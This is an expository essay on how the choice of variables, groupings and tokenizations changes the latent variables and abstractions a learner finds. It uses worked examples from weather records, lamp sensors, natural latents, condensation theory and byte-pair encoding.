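# How the division of raw data into variables affects the abstractions a learner finds

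## What it means to divide data into variables

A variable is a quantity that can take a different value from one case to the next, such as the noon temperature at an airport or the next word in a sentence. Methods in statistics and machine learning measure how one variable depends on another and look for hidden quantities that would explain the dependence. Raw data, however, come as a string of characters, a grid of pixels or a series of readings, so someone has to divide them by deciding which pieces count as one variable. The builders of a language model divide text into tokens, the units the model reads, and a climatologist divides a temperature record into days.

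A spreadsheet's columns already divide its data into variables. Video and other raw sensory data have no such columns, so a learner must find the variables as well as the relations between them, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. Readers of such a conclusion therefore have to ask whether each finding comes from the data or from the choice of variables.

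### One weather log, several sets of variables

Here is an invented log of temperatures in °C from two stations over two days.

| Station | Mon 06:00 | Mon 14:00 | Mon 22:00 | Tue 06:00 | Tue 14:00 | Tue 22:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 8 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Valley | 6 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose an analyst has many such logs. Treating each reading as a variable gives twelve variables, and the analyst will probably ask how well the morning temperature predicts the afternoon's. Grouping the readings by day gives two variables of six numbers each, and the natural question is how much Tuesday's readings depend on Monday's. Grouping by station also gives two variables of six numbers, but the natural question is then what the hill and the valley have in common. Averaging each station's readings by day leaves four numbers (11 and 7 for the hill, 12 and 7 for the valley).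 The analyst can use these to study whether warm days follow warm days, but not to study nights, because averaging hides variation within a day. On Tuesday, for example, both stations average 7, although the valley's temperature ranged over nine degrees and the hill's over five.

Even dividing temperature data by day requires someone to choose when the day ends. *An evaluation of the time of observation bias adjustment* (Vose, Williams and colleagues, 2003) describes how this choice affects records from the US Cooperative Observing Network, where volunteers run most stations. If a volunteer reads and resets the maximum and minimum thermometers at 17:00 on April 1 and a cold front arrives overnight, April 2 may never get as warm as it was at the reset. The maximum logged for April 2 is then the temperature from the previous afternoon. Such effects can shift a monthly mean by up to 2.0 °C.

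Over the twentieth century the volunteers moved from sunset readings to morning readings, which introduced a false cooling into the national record. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009), in *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2*, calculated that correcting for this change raises the 1895–2007 trend by about 0.015 °C per decade for daily maxima and about 0.022 °C per decade for minima. The warming does not depend on the correction. Vose and colleagues compared the corrected record with 248 other stations that had always ended the day at midnight, and both showed warming of 0.25 °C per decade between 1970 and 1995.

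### Dependence and information

The definitions can be illustrated with a smaller example of two stations and a weather front that passes on half of all days. Each station has rain with probability 0.9 on days with a front and 0.1 on other days. The front is the only link between the two stations.

A probability distribution over several variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values. Here it assigns 0.41 to rain at both stations, 0.41 to rain at neither, 0.09 to rain only on the hill and 0.09 to rain only in the valley.

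Two variables are independent if the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Each station has rain on half of all days, so independence would require a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for rain at both, but the actual figure is 0.41. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if the product rule holds once the third is fixed. The rule holds on front days, when each station has rain with probability 0.9 and both have rain with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

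Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, by the formula $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. Rain on the hill, at even odds, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two stations together have 1.68 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable gives about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B) = 1 + 1 - 1.68 = 0.32.$$

If the log has no column for fronts, the front is a latent variable, an unobserved variable that an analyst posits to explain why the observed variables depend on each other. *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) reviews several competing definitions. The most relevant here is local independence, which requires the observed variables to be conditionally independent given the latent variable, as they are given the front.

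The observations alone cannot determine which latent variable is right, or whether there is one. A model without a front, in which the valley has the same weather as the hill on 82% of days, gives exactly the same four probabilities. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start with two models that make the same predictions but have different latent variables, and ask when one model's latents are a function of the other's.

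An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters for some set of predictions and drops the rest. The number of wet stations (0, 1 or 2) is an abstraction suited to detecting fronts because it gives the same odds of a front as the full record. But a farmer who wants to know which field got the rain needs the full record.

### Regrouping, coarsening and mixing

Regrouping changes which pieces of data belong to the same variable but loses no information. If the fronts on two days of the rain log are independent, the four yes-or-no entries for those days have a joint entropy of 3.36 bits under any grouping. Grouping the entries by station gives two variables that share 0.64 bits of information, and an analyst would posit fronts to explain it. The variables are independent when the entries are grouped by day instead, so they have no shared information to explain.

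Coarsening replaces detailed values with a summary, which loses information except in the rare case where the detail was redundant. The number of wet stations has an entropy of 1.50 bits, compared with 1.68 bits for the full record. The missing 0.18 bits identify which station was wet on the 18% of days when only one was.

Mixing replaces variables with reversible combinations of them. Meteorologists do this when they convert between dew point and relative humidity. The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool to become saturated, while relative humidity compares the vapour in the air with the most it could hold at its current temperature. If the temperature is known, either measure can be calculated from the other, and *The Relationship between Relative Humidity and the Dewpoint Temperature in Moist Air* (Lawrence, 2005) gives the formula. Air with a steady dew point of 10 °C,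 for example, has a relative humidity of about 72% at 15 °C and 39% at 25 °C. The National Weather Service's *A Discussion of Water Vapor, Humidity, and Dewpoint, and Relationship to Precipitation* explains that this is why relative humidity generally peaks in the early morning and is lowest in the afternoon, even when the dew point does not change. In that case, an analyst with temperature and dew point would find no daily cycle in moisture, while an analyst with temperature and relative humidity would find that moisture falls as the air warms and rises as it cools.

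Mixing variables can remove the dependence between them. One example is to keep "rain on the hill" but replace "rain in the valley" with "the stations disagree". Each pair determines the other, so the joint entropy is still 1.68 bits. But the stations disagree on 18% of days whether or not the hill is wet, so the mutual information drops from 0.32 bits to zero.

In practice the operations are combined, and their order matters. Moving the end of the day from midnight to 17:00 regroups the readings, which anyone with the hourly data can undo. The volunteers then coarsened the data by keeping only each day's maximum and minimum, so climatologists can't move the boundary back exactly and have to estimate the correction. Vose and colleagues tested these estimates at 500 stations that had hourly data and found that the average remaining error was below 0.05 °C for most reading times.

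### Three ways a division can act on a learner

The way data is divided into variables can change which latent variables are defined. If the two variables are rain at each station, they share 0.32 bits of information, which the front accounts for. The variables "rain on the hill" and "the stations disagree" are independent, so a learner that looks for shared causes would not infer a front from them.

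A division can also coarsen the data by removing information that the learner would need. No amount of training or computing power can make up for that loss.

Or the information may all still be there in a form that is harder to learn from. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give encryption as the example. Encrypting a sentence leaves its mutual information with the sentence's sentiment untouched, because mutual information takes no account of the work of decoding, yet a model will find the sentiment far harder to predict. The measure they use comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let $V$ be the set of prediction rules available to the learner. The usable information in an input $X$ about a target $Y$ is

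$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any rule in $V$ can reach without seeing the input, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with the input. If $V$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $V$, reversible processing can raise or lower it.

Suppose a learner has to predict rain in the valley from the rain log and can use only one input variable. From the original pair of variables, it gets the full 1 bit of information by reading the valley column. From the mixed pair, it gets 0.32 bits by guessing that the valley matches the hill. A learner that can combine two inputs gets the full bit from either pair.

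For the same reason, a drop in benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, does not show what caused it. On the mixed pair, the one-input learner is right about the valley on 82% of days, down from 100%. If the valley column is deleted instead, the best possible learner is also right on 82% of days. A slightly better learner would recover everything in the first case, but no learner could in the second. A changed latent variable also lowers scores. A learner that stores only what its input variables have in common in effect stores the number of wet stations from the original pair, and is right about the valley on 91% of days. The variables in the mixed pair have nothing in common, so the learner stores nothing and its accuracy falls to 50%.

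Telling the cases apart requires further tests. One is to check whether the old variables can be rebuilt from the new ones. Another is to train a more capable learner. If the gap closes, the new variables already contained the information. If the gap remains, the test is largely inconclusive, because an even more capable learner might close it.

A worse prediction score does not necessarily mean that a model learned less. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders, with the final board either after or before the moves. By Shannon's measure, both orders contain the same information. The board-first games were harder to predict, but models trained on them absorbed more structure into their weights, by the paper's estimate. This difference disappeared at small computing budgets. Reordering data is not quite the same as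 dividing it into different variables, and the estimate measures the amount of structure without identifying it. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust prediction scores as a guide to what a model has learned.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the rain log, the front model has an arrow from the front to each station, while its rival has a single arrow from the hill to the valley. Both fit the log perfectly, so dependence in the data does not determine the arrows. Independence does not determine them either. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which one variable affects another while a hidden common cause pushes the opposite way with equal strength, so the two look unrelated. Coarsening can also add arrows.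 *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei about one series that influences another with a delay and never the reverse. Averaging both over longer periods can make the influence seem to run both ways, because the delay disappears inside the averaging period.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it. Seeing rain on the hill raises the probability of rain in the valley to 0.82 under both graphs. Causing rain on the hill, say by seeding clouds there, leaves that probability at 0.5 if the front model is right but raises it to 0.82 if the rival model is right. An experiment can therefore distinguish models that observation alone cannot. But it requires a variable that somebody can set, and Soares and colleagues caution that real variables often have no clearly defined intervention. This problem is common with summaries.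 *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, where "raise the total" is ambiguous because there are different kinds of cholesterol to raise. "Set Tuesday's average to 7 °C" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean a mild, even day or a freezing night with a hot afternoon.

### A finding that depended on the division

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree it warms (the Clausius–Clapeyron relation), and climatologists long expected the heaviest rain to intensify at about the same rate. University of Potsdam's *Extreme Rainfall* (2025) recounts how Lenderink and van Meijgaard challenged this in 2008, when they concluded from a long Dutch record that extreme rain, particularly from thunderstorms, could intensify by 14% per degree. Their work was cited more than a thousand times, but for 17 years nobody could clearly confirm or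 reject it.

Da Silva and Haerter (2025), in *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation*, re-examined the question using ten-minute records from 514 German stations and a map of lightning strikes. They counted rain as thunderstorm rain if lightning struck within 5 km during the same ten minutes, and as steady rain if none struck within 300 km over three hours. About half the records fitted neither definition, so they put those in a separate class. Thunderstorm and steady extremes each rose at close to the expected 7% per degree. Extremes of all rain combined rose at nearly twice that rate, because thunderstorm extremes are about eight times as heavy as steady ones and thunderstorms make up a growing share of rain as the air gets warmer and moister. When the researchers widened the lightning radius from 5 km to 300 km, the rate for "thunderstorm rain" went from about 0.9 to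 about 1.5 times the expected rate. Earlier studies had classified rain over tens of kilometres and several hours, which was coarse enough to count some steady rain as thunderstorm rain.

The doubling correctly describes all rain taken together, and is wrong only as a claim about what happens inside a thunderstorm. The combined figure may well be the right one for flood planning, because Da Silva and Haerter found that large storm clusters, which contain both kinds of rain, do intensify faster than 7% per degree.

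## How grouping decides which hidden variable the parts share

Regrouping the rain log changed whether its two variables had anything in common. Regrouping can also replace the shared variable with an unrelated one. This can happen with only three sensors, in an example small enough to check by hand.

### Three sensors and two lamps

Two lamps are each on half the time, independently of each other, and the bits s and t record their states. Sensor A sees only the first lamp (A = s), sensor B sees both (B = (s, t)), and sensor C sees only the second (C = t). The three readings together have an entropy of 2 bits however they are grouped, because they record only the states of the two lamps.

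Suppose an analyst treats A and B as one variable and C as another. The first variable has 2 bits of entropy, the second has 1 and the two together have 2, so their mutual information is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. That bit is the state of lamp t, the only thing both variables register. The other ways of grouping the three sensors into two variables give different answers.

| Grouping | Entropy of each part | Mutual information | What the parts share |
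|---|---|---|---|
| AB and C | 2 bits, 1 bit | 1 bit | t |
| A and BC | 1 bit, 2 bits | 1 bit | s |
| B and AC | 2 bits, 2 bits | 2 bits | s and t |

An analyst who groups the sensors as AB and C will posit lamp t as the hidden variable, and one who groups them as A and BC will posit lamp s. The lamps are independent, so one analyst's hidden variable carries no information about the other's. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and more data would not make them agree.

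### Mediation and redundancy

The phrase "what the parts share" needs a definition before anyone can prove much about it. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if the parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed, which is the local independence that Bollen describes. It satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions with

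$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) = \dots = f_n(X_n).$$

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing that some part lacks. The unknown bias of a die is an example of mediation, since the rolls are independent given the bias. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example of redundancy, since a viewer can recover it from any one of several small patches.

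With the sensors grouped as AB and C, lamp t passes both the mediation and redundancy tests. Mediation holds because fixing t makes C constant, and therefore independent of AB. Redundancy holds because both parts reveal t. Lamp s fails mediation because fixing it leaves both parts varying with t, and it fails redundancy because C does not reveal it. The pair (s, t) satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, since C reveals only t.

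When A is one part and BC the other, the parts share s instead of t, so the natural latent is s. When B is one part and AC the other, each part contains both bits, so the natural latent is the pair (s, t).

If the three sensors stay separate, there is no natural latent, because no variable satisfies both redundancy and mediation. A redundant variable must be computable from A alone and also from C alone, so it must be both a function of s and a function of t. But the lamps are independent and every combination occurs, so s can change while t stays the same. The variable therefore cannot depend on s, and by the same argument it cannot depend on t. Only a constant is left, which contains 0 bits and does not explain why A and B agree about lamp s. A mediator contains 2 bits, because it has to fix s to make A and B independent and fix t to make B and C independent.

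The obvious candidates for the latent still fail if the conditions are loosened slightly. If the latent is the pair (s, t), sensor A leaves 1 bit of it unknown. If the latent is s alone, sensor C leaves 1 bit unknown, and B and C share a bit that s does not explain.

### Why two agents can translate, and what they must agree on first

The central theorem in *Natural Latents* is that if a latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation over a set of parts and another latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

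The exact version has a short proof. Given a value of $\Lambda$, two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so they are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of $\Lambda$ goes with a single value of $\Lambda'$.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information, and also the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in the labels of their values.

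Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent has to satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that she could compute her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses. If her latent is natural, the theorem guarantees this. The converse also holds. Bob could use the first observable itself as his latent, because the two observables are trivially independent once the first is fixed, or he could use the second for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from either observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

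All of this applies within one division of the data, which the theorem does not supply. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on some way to break up what they observe into parts, and they call this assumption crucial. It is weaker than it may sound, because the agents need only one such division in common and may disagree about everything else they observe.

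Suppose Alice groups the sensors as AB and C, and Bob groups them as A and BC. They predict the sensors equally well and each has a natural latent, but Alice's is t and Bob's is s, so neither can compute anything about the other's. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that Bob's latent mediates between Alice's parts, but it shows that translation can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. Translation fails here because Bob kept only what his own grouping required. If he had kept both lamps in his model, his latent would have satisfied mediation under every grouping, and Alice could have computed t from it.

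### Larger parts

For two parts, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second and the parts are independent once that common value is fixed. Noisy measurements almost never meet this condition unless the parts are already independent, in which case the latent is a constant, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the dependence, in bits, that remains between the two parts once the latent is fixed, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about the latent that either part leaves. Given any exact mediator, at most $2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty remain about an approximate natural latent. An approximate mediator adds its own $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ to this bound.

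Grouping can change $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ greatly. In the rain log, the front satisfies mediation exactly, but rain at one station leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a front passed, so the bound is 0.94 bits. Since the front has only 1 bit of entropy, this bound leaves plenty of room for other latents, such as the rain on the hill itself. If there are instead ten stations with the same odds, and the analyst groups them into two sets of five, one set leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the front, and the bound falls to 0.09 bits. Any latent that explains why the two sets depend on each other must then contain almost all the information about the front.

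Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500. Treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor bound, and the two groups should give a much better one. They work through a similar case with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median of the flips), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

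Their physical example is temperature, which is approximately a natural latent over well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. Each chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of the chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is fixed. This holds only for large chunks. Temperature is nowhere near a natural latent over single molecules, because each molecule gives a poor estimate of it. For an ideal gas, an estimate from the speed of one molecule has a typical error of about 80%, compared with about 0.1% for an estimate from a million molecules.

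Making the parts larger gives more precision about the front, but it also loses anything that only the members of one part have in common. Merging A and B lost lamp s in this way. Similarly, if the five stations in one set all stand on the same hillside and share a local fog, a latent that mediates between the two sets need not include the fog.

### Condensation

One latent cannot adequately describe what three separate sensors share, because different pairs of them share different things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows many latents, each labeled with the variables it concerns. *Condensation* (2025), Demski's introduction to the theory, illustrates it with an information desk. The clerks keep their facts in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag.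 The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched, so a fact that helps with two questions belongs in one notebook with two tags.

In the probabilistic version, the questions become *given variables* and the notebooks become latents. There can be one latent $Y_S$ for each set $S$ of given variables, where $S$ lists the variables it contributes to. The latents that contribute to a given variable must be enough to reconstruct it. For a question about a set $Q$ of given variables, the conditioned score is

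$$\text{score}(Q) = \sum_{S \,\cap\, Q \neq \varnothing} H\big(Y_S \mid Y_T \text{ for every } T \text{ that strictly contains } S\big).$$

The sum covers every latent that contributes to something in $Q$. Its terms are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches every notebook that has all the same tags and more, so the one with fewer tags can omit whatever the others contain. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the variables in $Q$, and Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals that entropy for every $Q$.

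The three sensors have a perfect condensation, with lamp s filed under A and B, and lamp t filed under B and C. The table compares it with two alternatives, one that files both lamps under all three sensors and one that gives each sensor a private copy of its reading.

| Question about | Lowest possible | s under AB, t under BC | Both under ABC | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
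| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Private copies are less efficient only when a visitor asks about several sensors at once. The theory therefore depends heavily on the assumption that visitors ask several questions together, which *Condensation* describes as hard to justify except by the results it leads to.

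Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two systems of latents for the same given variables. For any set $S$ of those variables, a system's pool consists of the latent filed under $S$ and all those filed under larger sets containing $S$. If both systems are perfect, each one's pool determines the other's. If both are nearly perfect, this holds approximately under some further conditions. For the set {A, B}, the pool contains only s. Every perfect condensation of the three sensors therefore has lamp s filed under {A, B} and lamp t filed under {B, C}, up to relabelling. So condensation recovers both lamps even though no natural latent exists in this case.

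This recovery depends on which variables are given. If we merge A and B into one variable, AB, the perfect condensation assigns t to both remaining variables and s to AB alone. Lamp s, which A and B used to share, is now private to AB. Demski compares such private latents to the noise that remains after all the common information is removed.

While A and B were separate, s was the only possible answer, apart from its labels. Merging them also removes this uniqueness. An analyst could replace s with the bit "the lamps disagree", which together with t is just as good for reconstructing AB, and every score would stay perfect. The agreement theorem permits this because it applies to s and t together, and the new pair contains the same 2 bits. Merging A and C instead gives two variables that both contain the two lamps. Any labelling of the four combinations then works, and the merged variables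 don't indicate whether there are two lamps or one lamp with four settings.

Some sets of variables have no perfect condensation. One example is two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. A perfect score for a question about one variable requires fetching nothing beyond that variable's own content, so a latent filed under two variables would have to be computable from either alone. No informative latent meets this condition when the variables are independent. Each variable therefore needs a private copy, and a question about all three scores 3 bits when the lowest possible score is 2. If an analyst merges the first two bits into one variable, a perfect condensation exists, with the third bit as the shared latent. Merging creates a shared variable here, whereas it hid one in the sensor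 example.

The theory starts from variables that are already given, not from raw data. According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski suggests reading the given variables as the questions somebody wants answered. Demski also reports that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective and aims for something that different observers can share without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski notes that the mathematics nonetheless gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling. These claims can both be right because the set is correct relative to a particular list of given variables.

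### Joined coin flips and a random walk

Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which replaces random variables with strings and entropy with the length of the text. Grouping matters even more in this version. Suppose each variable is one flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In the probabilistic version, if the bias is unknown beforehand, it becomes the latent that contributes to every flip. *Condensation* points out that in the algorithmic version, a written record of one flip takes a full bit, however biased the coin is. There is then no reason to posit the bias as a latent, because knowing it doesn't shorten the text.

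A clerk who groups the flips into pairs can write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. This shortens the average record from 2 bits per pair to 1.29. Longer blocks come closer to the limit of 0.47 bits per flip, and over enough flips the saving exceeds the bits needed to record the bias. The bias therefore appears as a latent only when the flips are grouped, although the coin and the results are the same.

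*Condensation* notes that joining flips into a compressed block improves the score when visitors ask about most of them, but could be disastrous when visitors ask about only one or two, since the clerk must fetch the whole block. The best block size therefore depends on which questions are common, a dependence the theory otherwise avoids. One possible fix is to let symbols have fractional lengths, in this case about 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 for tails, so that even a single flip could have a short record without being joined to others. The details of this scheme are unsettled.

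Two analysts can agree on every given variable and still choose different latents. One example is a random walk of 1,024 steps, each forward or back with equal probability, where the given variables are the walker's positions after each step. Once the position at step 512 is fixed, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones, so that position is a reasonable latent. An analyst can then cut each half in the same way, and continue until the pieces are small. The same independence holds at other steps, so a second analyst could make the first cut at step 500 and build an equally valid tree of latents.

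The latents in these trees do not match one to one. The position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy, and knowing the position at step 512 still leaves 2.8 bits. The first analyst can reduce this to 1.5 bits by using finer cuts, which give the positions at steps 496 and 504. A few latents from one tree therefore largely determine one latent from the other, and the analysts can translate approximately. One more halving would put a cut at step 500, but it would divide only the eight steps between 496 and 504, whereas the second analyst's cut there divides the whole walk, so neither tree has a latent equivalent to the first cut in the other.

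The lamps were easier because each was a distinct thing that particular sensors registered. A random walk has structure at every scale, with no natural place to divide one scale from the next. Magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism are similar, and physicists describe them with renormalization, a family of methods for replacing fine variables with coarser ones. If most real data resemble the walk more than the lamps, few-to-one agreement is probably the most that a theorem of this sort could establish.

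### When the variables themselves are mixtures

The changes so far have regrouped the sensors or readings without altering them. Natural latents and condensation are just as sensitive to mixing as to regrouping.

Two particles sit on a line. Half the time both are near +5 mm and half the time both are near −5 mm, and each has its own independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) jitter of about 1 mm. Either particle's position reveals which side the pair is on. The side also accounts for all the dependence between the positions, so it is very nearly a natural latent, with 1 bit of entropy. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and the signed distance between its members, which can be calculated from the two positions and vice versa. The centre still reveals the side, but the distance depends only on the jitter. With equal Gaussian jitters, the distance is exactly independent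 of the centre, so these two variables share no information for a latent to explain.

The same thing happens with two Gaussian variables that have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. Their mutual information is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - \rho^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.36 \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

The covariance of their sum and difference is the first variance minus the second, which is zero here. For jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence, so the sum and difference share 0 bits. This result depends on the units. If the analyst doubles the numbers in one column, say by recording half-metres instead of metres, the original pair still shares 0.74 bits, but the new sum and difference share 0.68 bits.

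Copying a variable also affects what the variables share. If two sensors are independent and someone adds an exact duplicate of the first, everything the first sensor measures becomes information that two variables share. An analyst looking for common causes will find one that comes only from the duplication.

These cases are a problem if reasonable choices of variables can lead to different latents. The centre of mass is evidence that they can, because it is one of the most reasonable variables in physics.

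### Does physical locality pick out the parts?

One defence is that the physical world favours a particular division into variables. Physical influences travel through space from each place to its neighbours, so it makes sense to treat patches of space and time as the variables. A variable that mixed the states of five distant patches would be an odd choice, and an animal's ordinary sensations would not mix them that way. Within a patch, any reversible change of description leaves every natural latent the same, because mediation and redundancy depend only on what each part determines. Such changes include recording the patch's temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or reversibly mixing numbers that all belong to that patch.

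Abstraction usually means summarising the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant far away. In a set of slides on abstraction, Wentworth makes the empirical claim that in practice we can pick the chunks so that these summaries have few dimensions. Wentworth argues that something like this must be true fairly often, or science would not work the way it does. That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that useful chunks exist. But this account starts with picking the chunks, and a learner with only a stream of raw data would still have to find them.

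The centre of mass is also a problem for the argument from locality. It depends on every particle, however far apart they are, yet physicists use it all the time. Allowing only local changes of description doesn't easily rule out such variables, because many local changes can combine into a global one. If the particles are in a row, we can replace the second position with the sum of the first two, then replace the third with the sum of itself and the new second variable, and continue along the row. Each step is reversible and involves only two neighbours, but the last variable is the sum of all the positions, which for equal masses is the centre of mass multiplied by the number of particles. A defender of locality could limit the number of steps, but would then need a reason for the limit.

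A preference for local parts also does not settle where to divide neighbouring sensors. If the three sensors sit in a row in the order A, B, C, the preference rules out grouping A with C, because they are not neighbours. It does not decide between grouping A with B and grouping B with C, but one of these makes t the shared variable and the other makes it s.

The argument is strongest when the parts are far apart compared with their size. For example, moving the edge of a chunk of gas by a millimetre barely affects what it shares with another chunk a metre away. The argument is much weaker for adjacent parts, where the choice of boundary determines which details fall on both sides of it.

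### Sensors and goals

Even if physics settled the boundaries, people might want different summaries of what lies inside them. Describing a gas by its pressure groups together all the arrangements of its molecules that have the same pressure. Someone who cares only about the position of one molecule would group the arrangements differently and find the pressure almost useless. On this argument, pressure is a natural summary for people because they care about large-scale effects.

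There is a good reply, at least for predictions. The molecules move chaotically, so small errors in measuring them grow very quickly. Predicting where one molecule will be much later would require extremely precise measurements of the molecules now. With ordinary instruments, an observer can learn very little about the molecule's later position, and the pressure, volume and temperature already provide nearly all of that information. People who want to predict that position therefore have no better summary to choose, whatever their goals.

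But this reply relies on the limits of ordinary instruments. An observer's senses and tools determine which states of the world it can tell apart, and which summaries are natural depends on those distinctions. The observer's goal also matters, because the observer may keep everything it can usefully predict from its sensors or only what bears on one particular quantity.

Defining a summary as natural if it helps to predict many other things does not solve this problem, because anyone can invent as many variables as they like that a given summary predicts, for example by combining the summary with small amounts of irrelevant detail. Counting these variables is informative only with a prior list of the variables that matter, and the definition was supposed to provide that list.

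A more promising argument is that capable observers extend their senses with instruments. People cannot see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras and now reason easily about heat patterns. Observers with many possible goals have reason to extend their instruments because they do not know in advance which distinctions they will need, and their summaries may become more alike as a result. This is plausible for quantities like temperature that matter for many purposes, but less convincing for an observer with one narrow and unusual goal. The argument also includes no estimate of how much overlap to expect.

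## Splitting text into tokens

The sensor readings stayed in the groups the analyst chose. A language model also starts from a fixed grouping, because a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. But the model can recombine the tokens as it processes them, so the initial grouping may matter less. Researchers have tested this by training similar models with different tokenizers and by looking for representations of whole words inside models that receive the words in pieces.

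### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. It starts with single bytes as tokens. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, one per letter in plain English. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Merges do not cross spaces.

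Suppose the sample is a weather diary that contains "rain" five times, "rainy" three times, "windy" four times and "wind" twice. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters a, d, i, n, r, w and y. All 14 words contain "i" followed by "n", so these two letters merge first.

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | "windy" becomes | "rainy" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 14 | w in d y | r a in y |
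| 2 | r + a (tied with a + in) | 8 | w in d y | ra in y |
| 3 | ra + in | 8 | w in d y | rain y |
| 4 | w + in (tied with in + d) | 6 | win d y | rain y |
| 5 | win + d | 6 | wind y | rain y |
| 6 | wind + y | 4 | windy | rain y |

If a builder stops after four merges, "windy" is three tokens, but after six it is one. The split also depends on the sample. If the diary had one more "rainy" and one fewer "windy", the sixth merge would produce "rainy" and leave "windy" as two tokens.

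The tokens also depend on how pairs are counted. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares byte-pair encoding with WordPiece, which divides each pair's count by the counts of its two parts and so favours parts that seldom occur separately. On the diary, WordPiece would merge "r" with "a" first and "d" with "y" second. The second merge splits the stem of "windy".

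Real tokenizers make many cuts like this. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the tokenizer of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four.

### What a token's number hides

The model receives each token as an identity number. If we number the diary's letters 0 to 6 in alphabetical order and the merged tokens 7 to 12, "rain" is 9 and "rainy" is 9 followed by 6, while "wind" is 11 and "windy" is 12. Nothing about the numbers 11 and 12 indicates that "wind" and "windy" share four letters.

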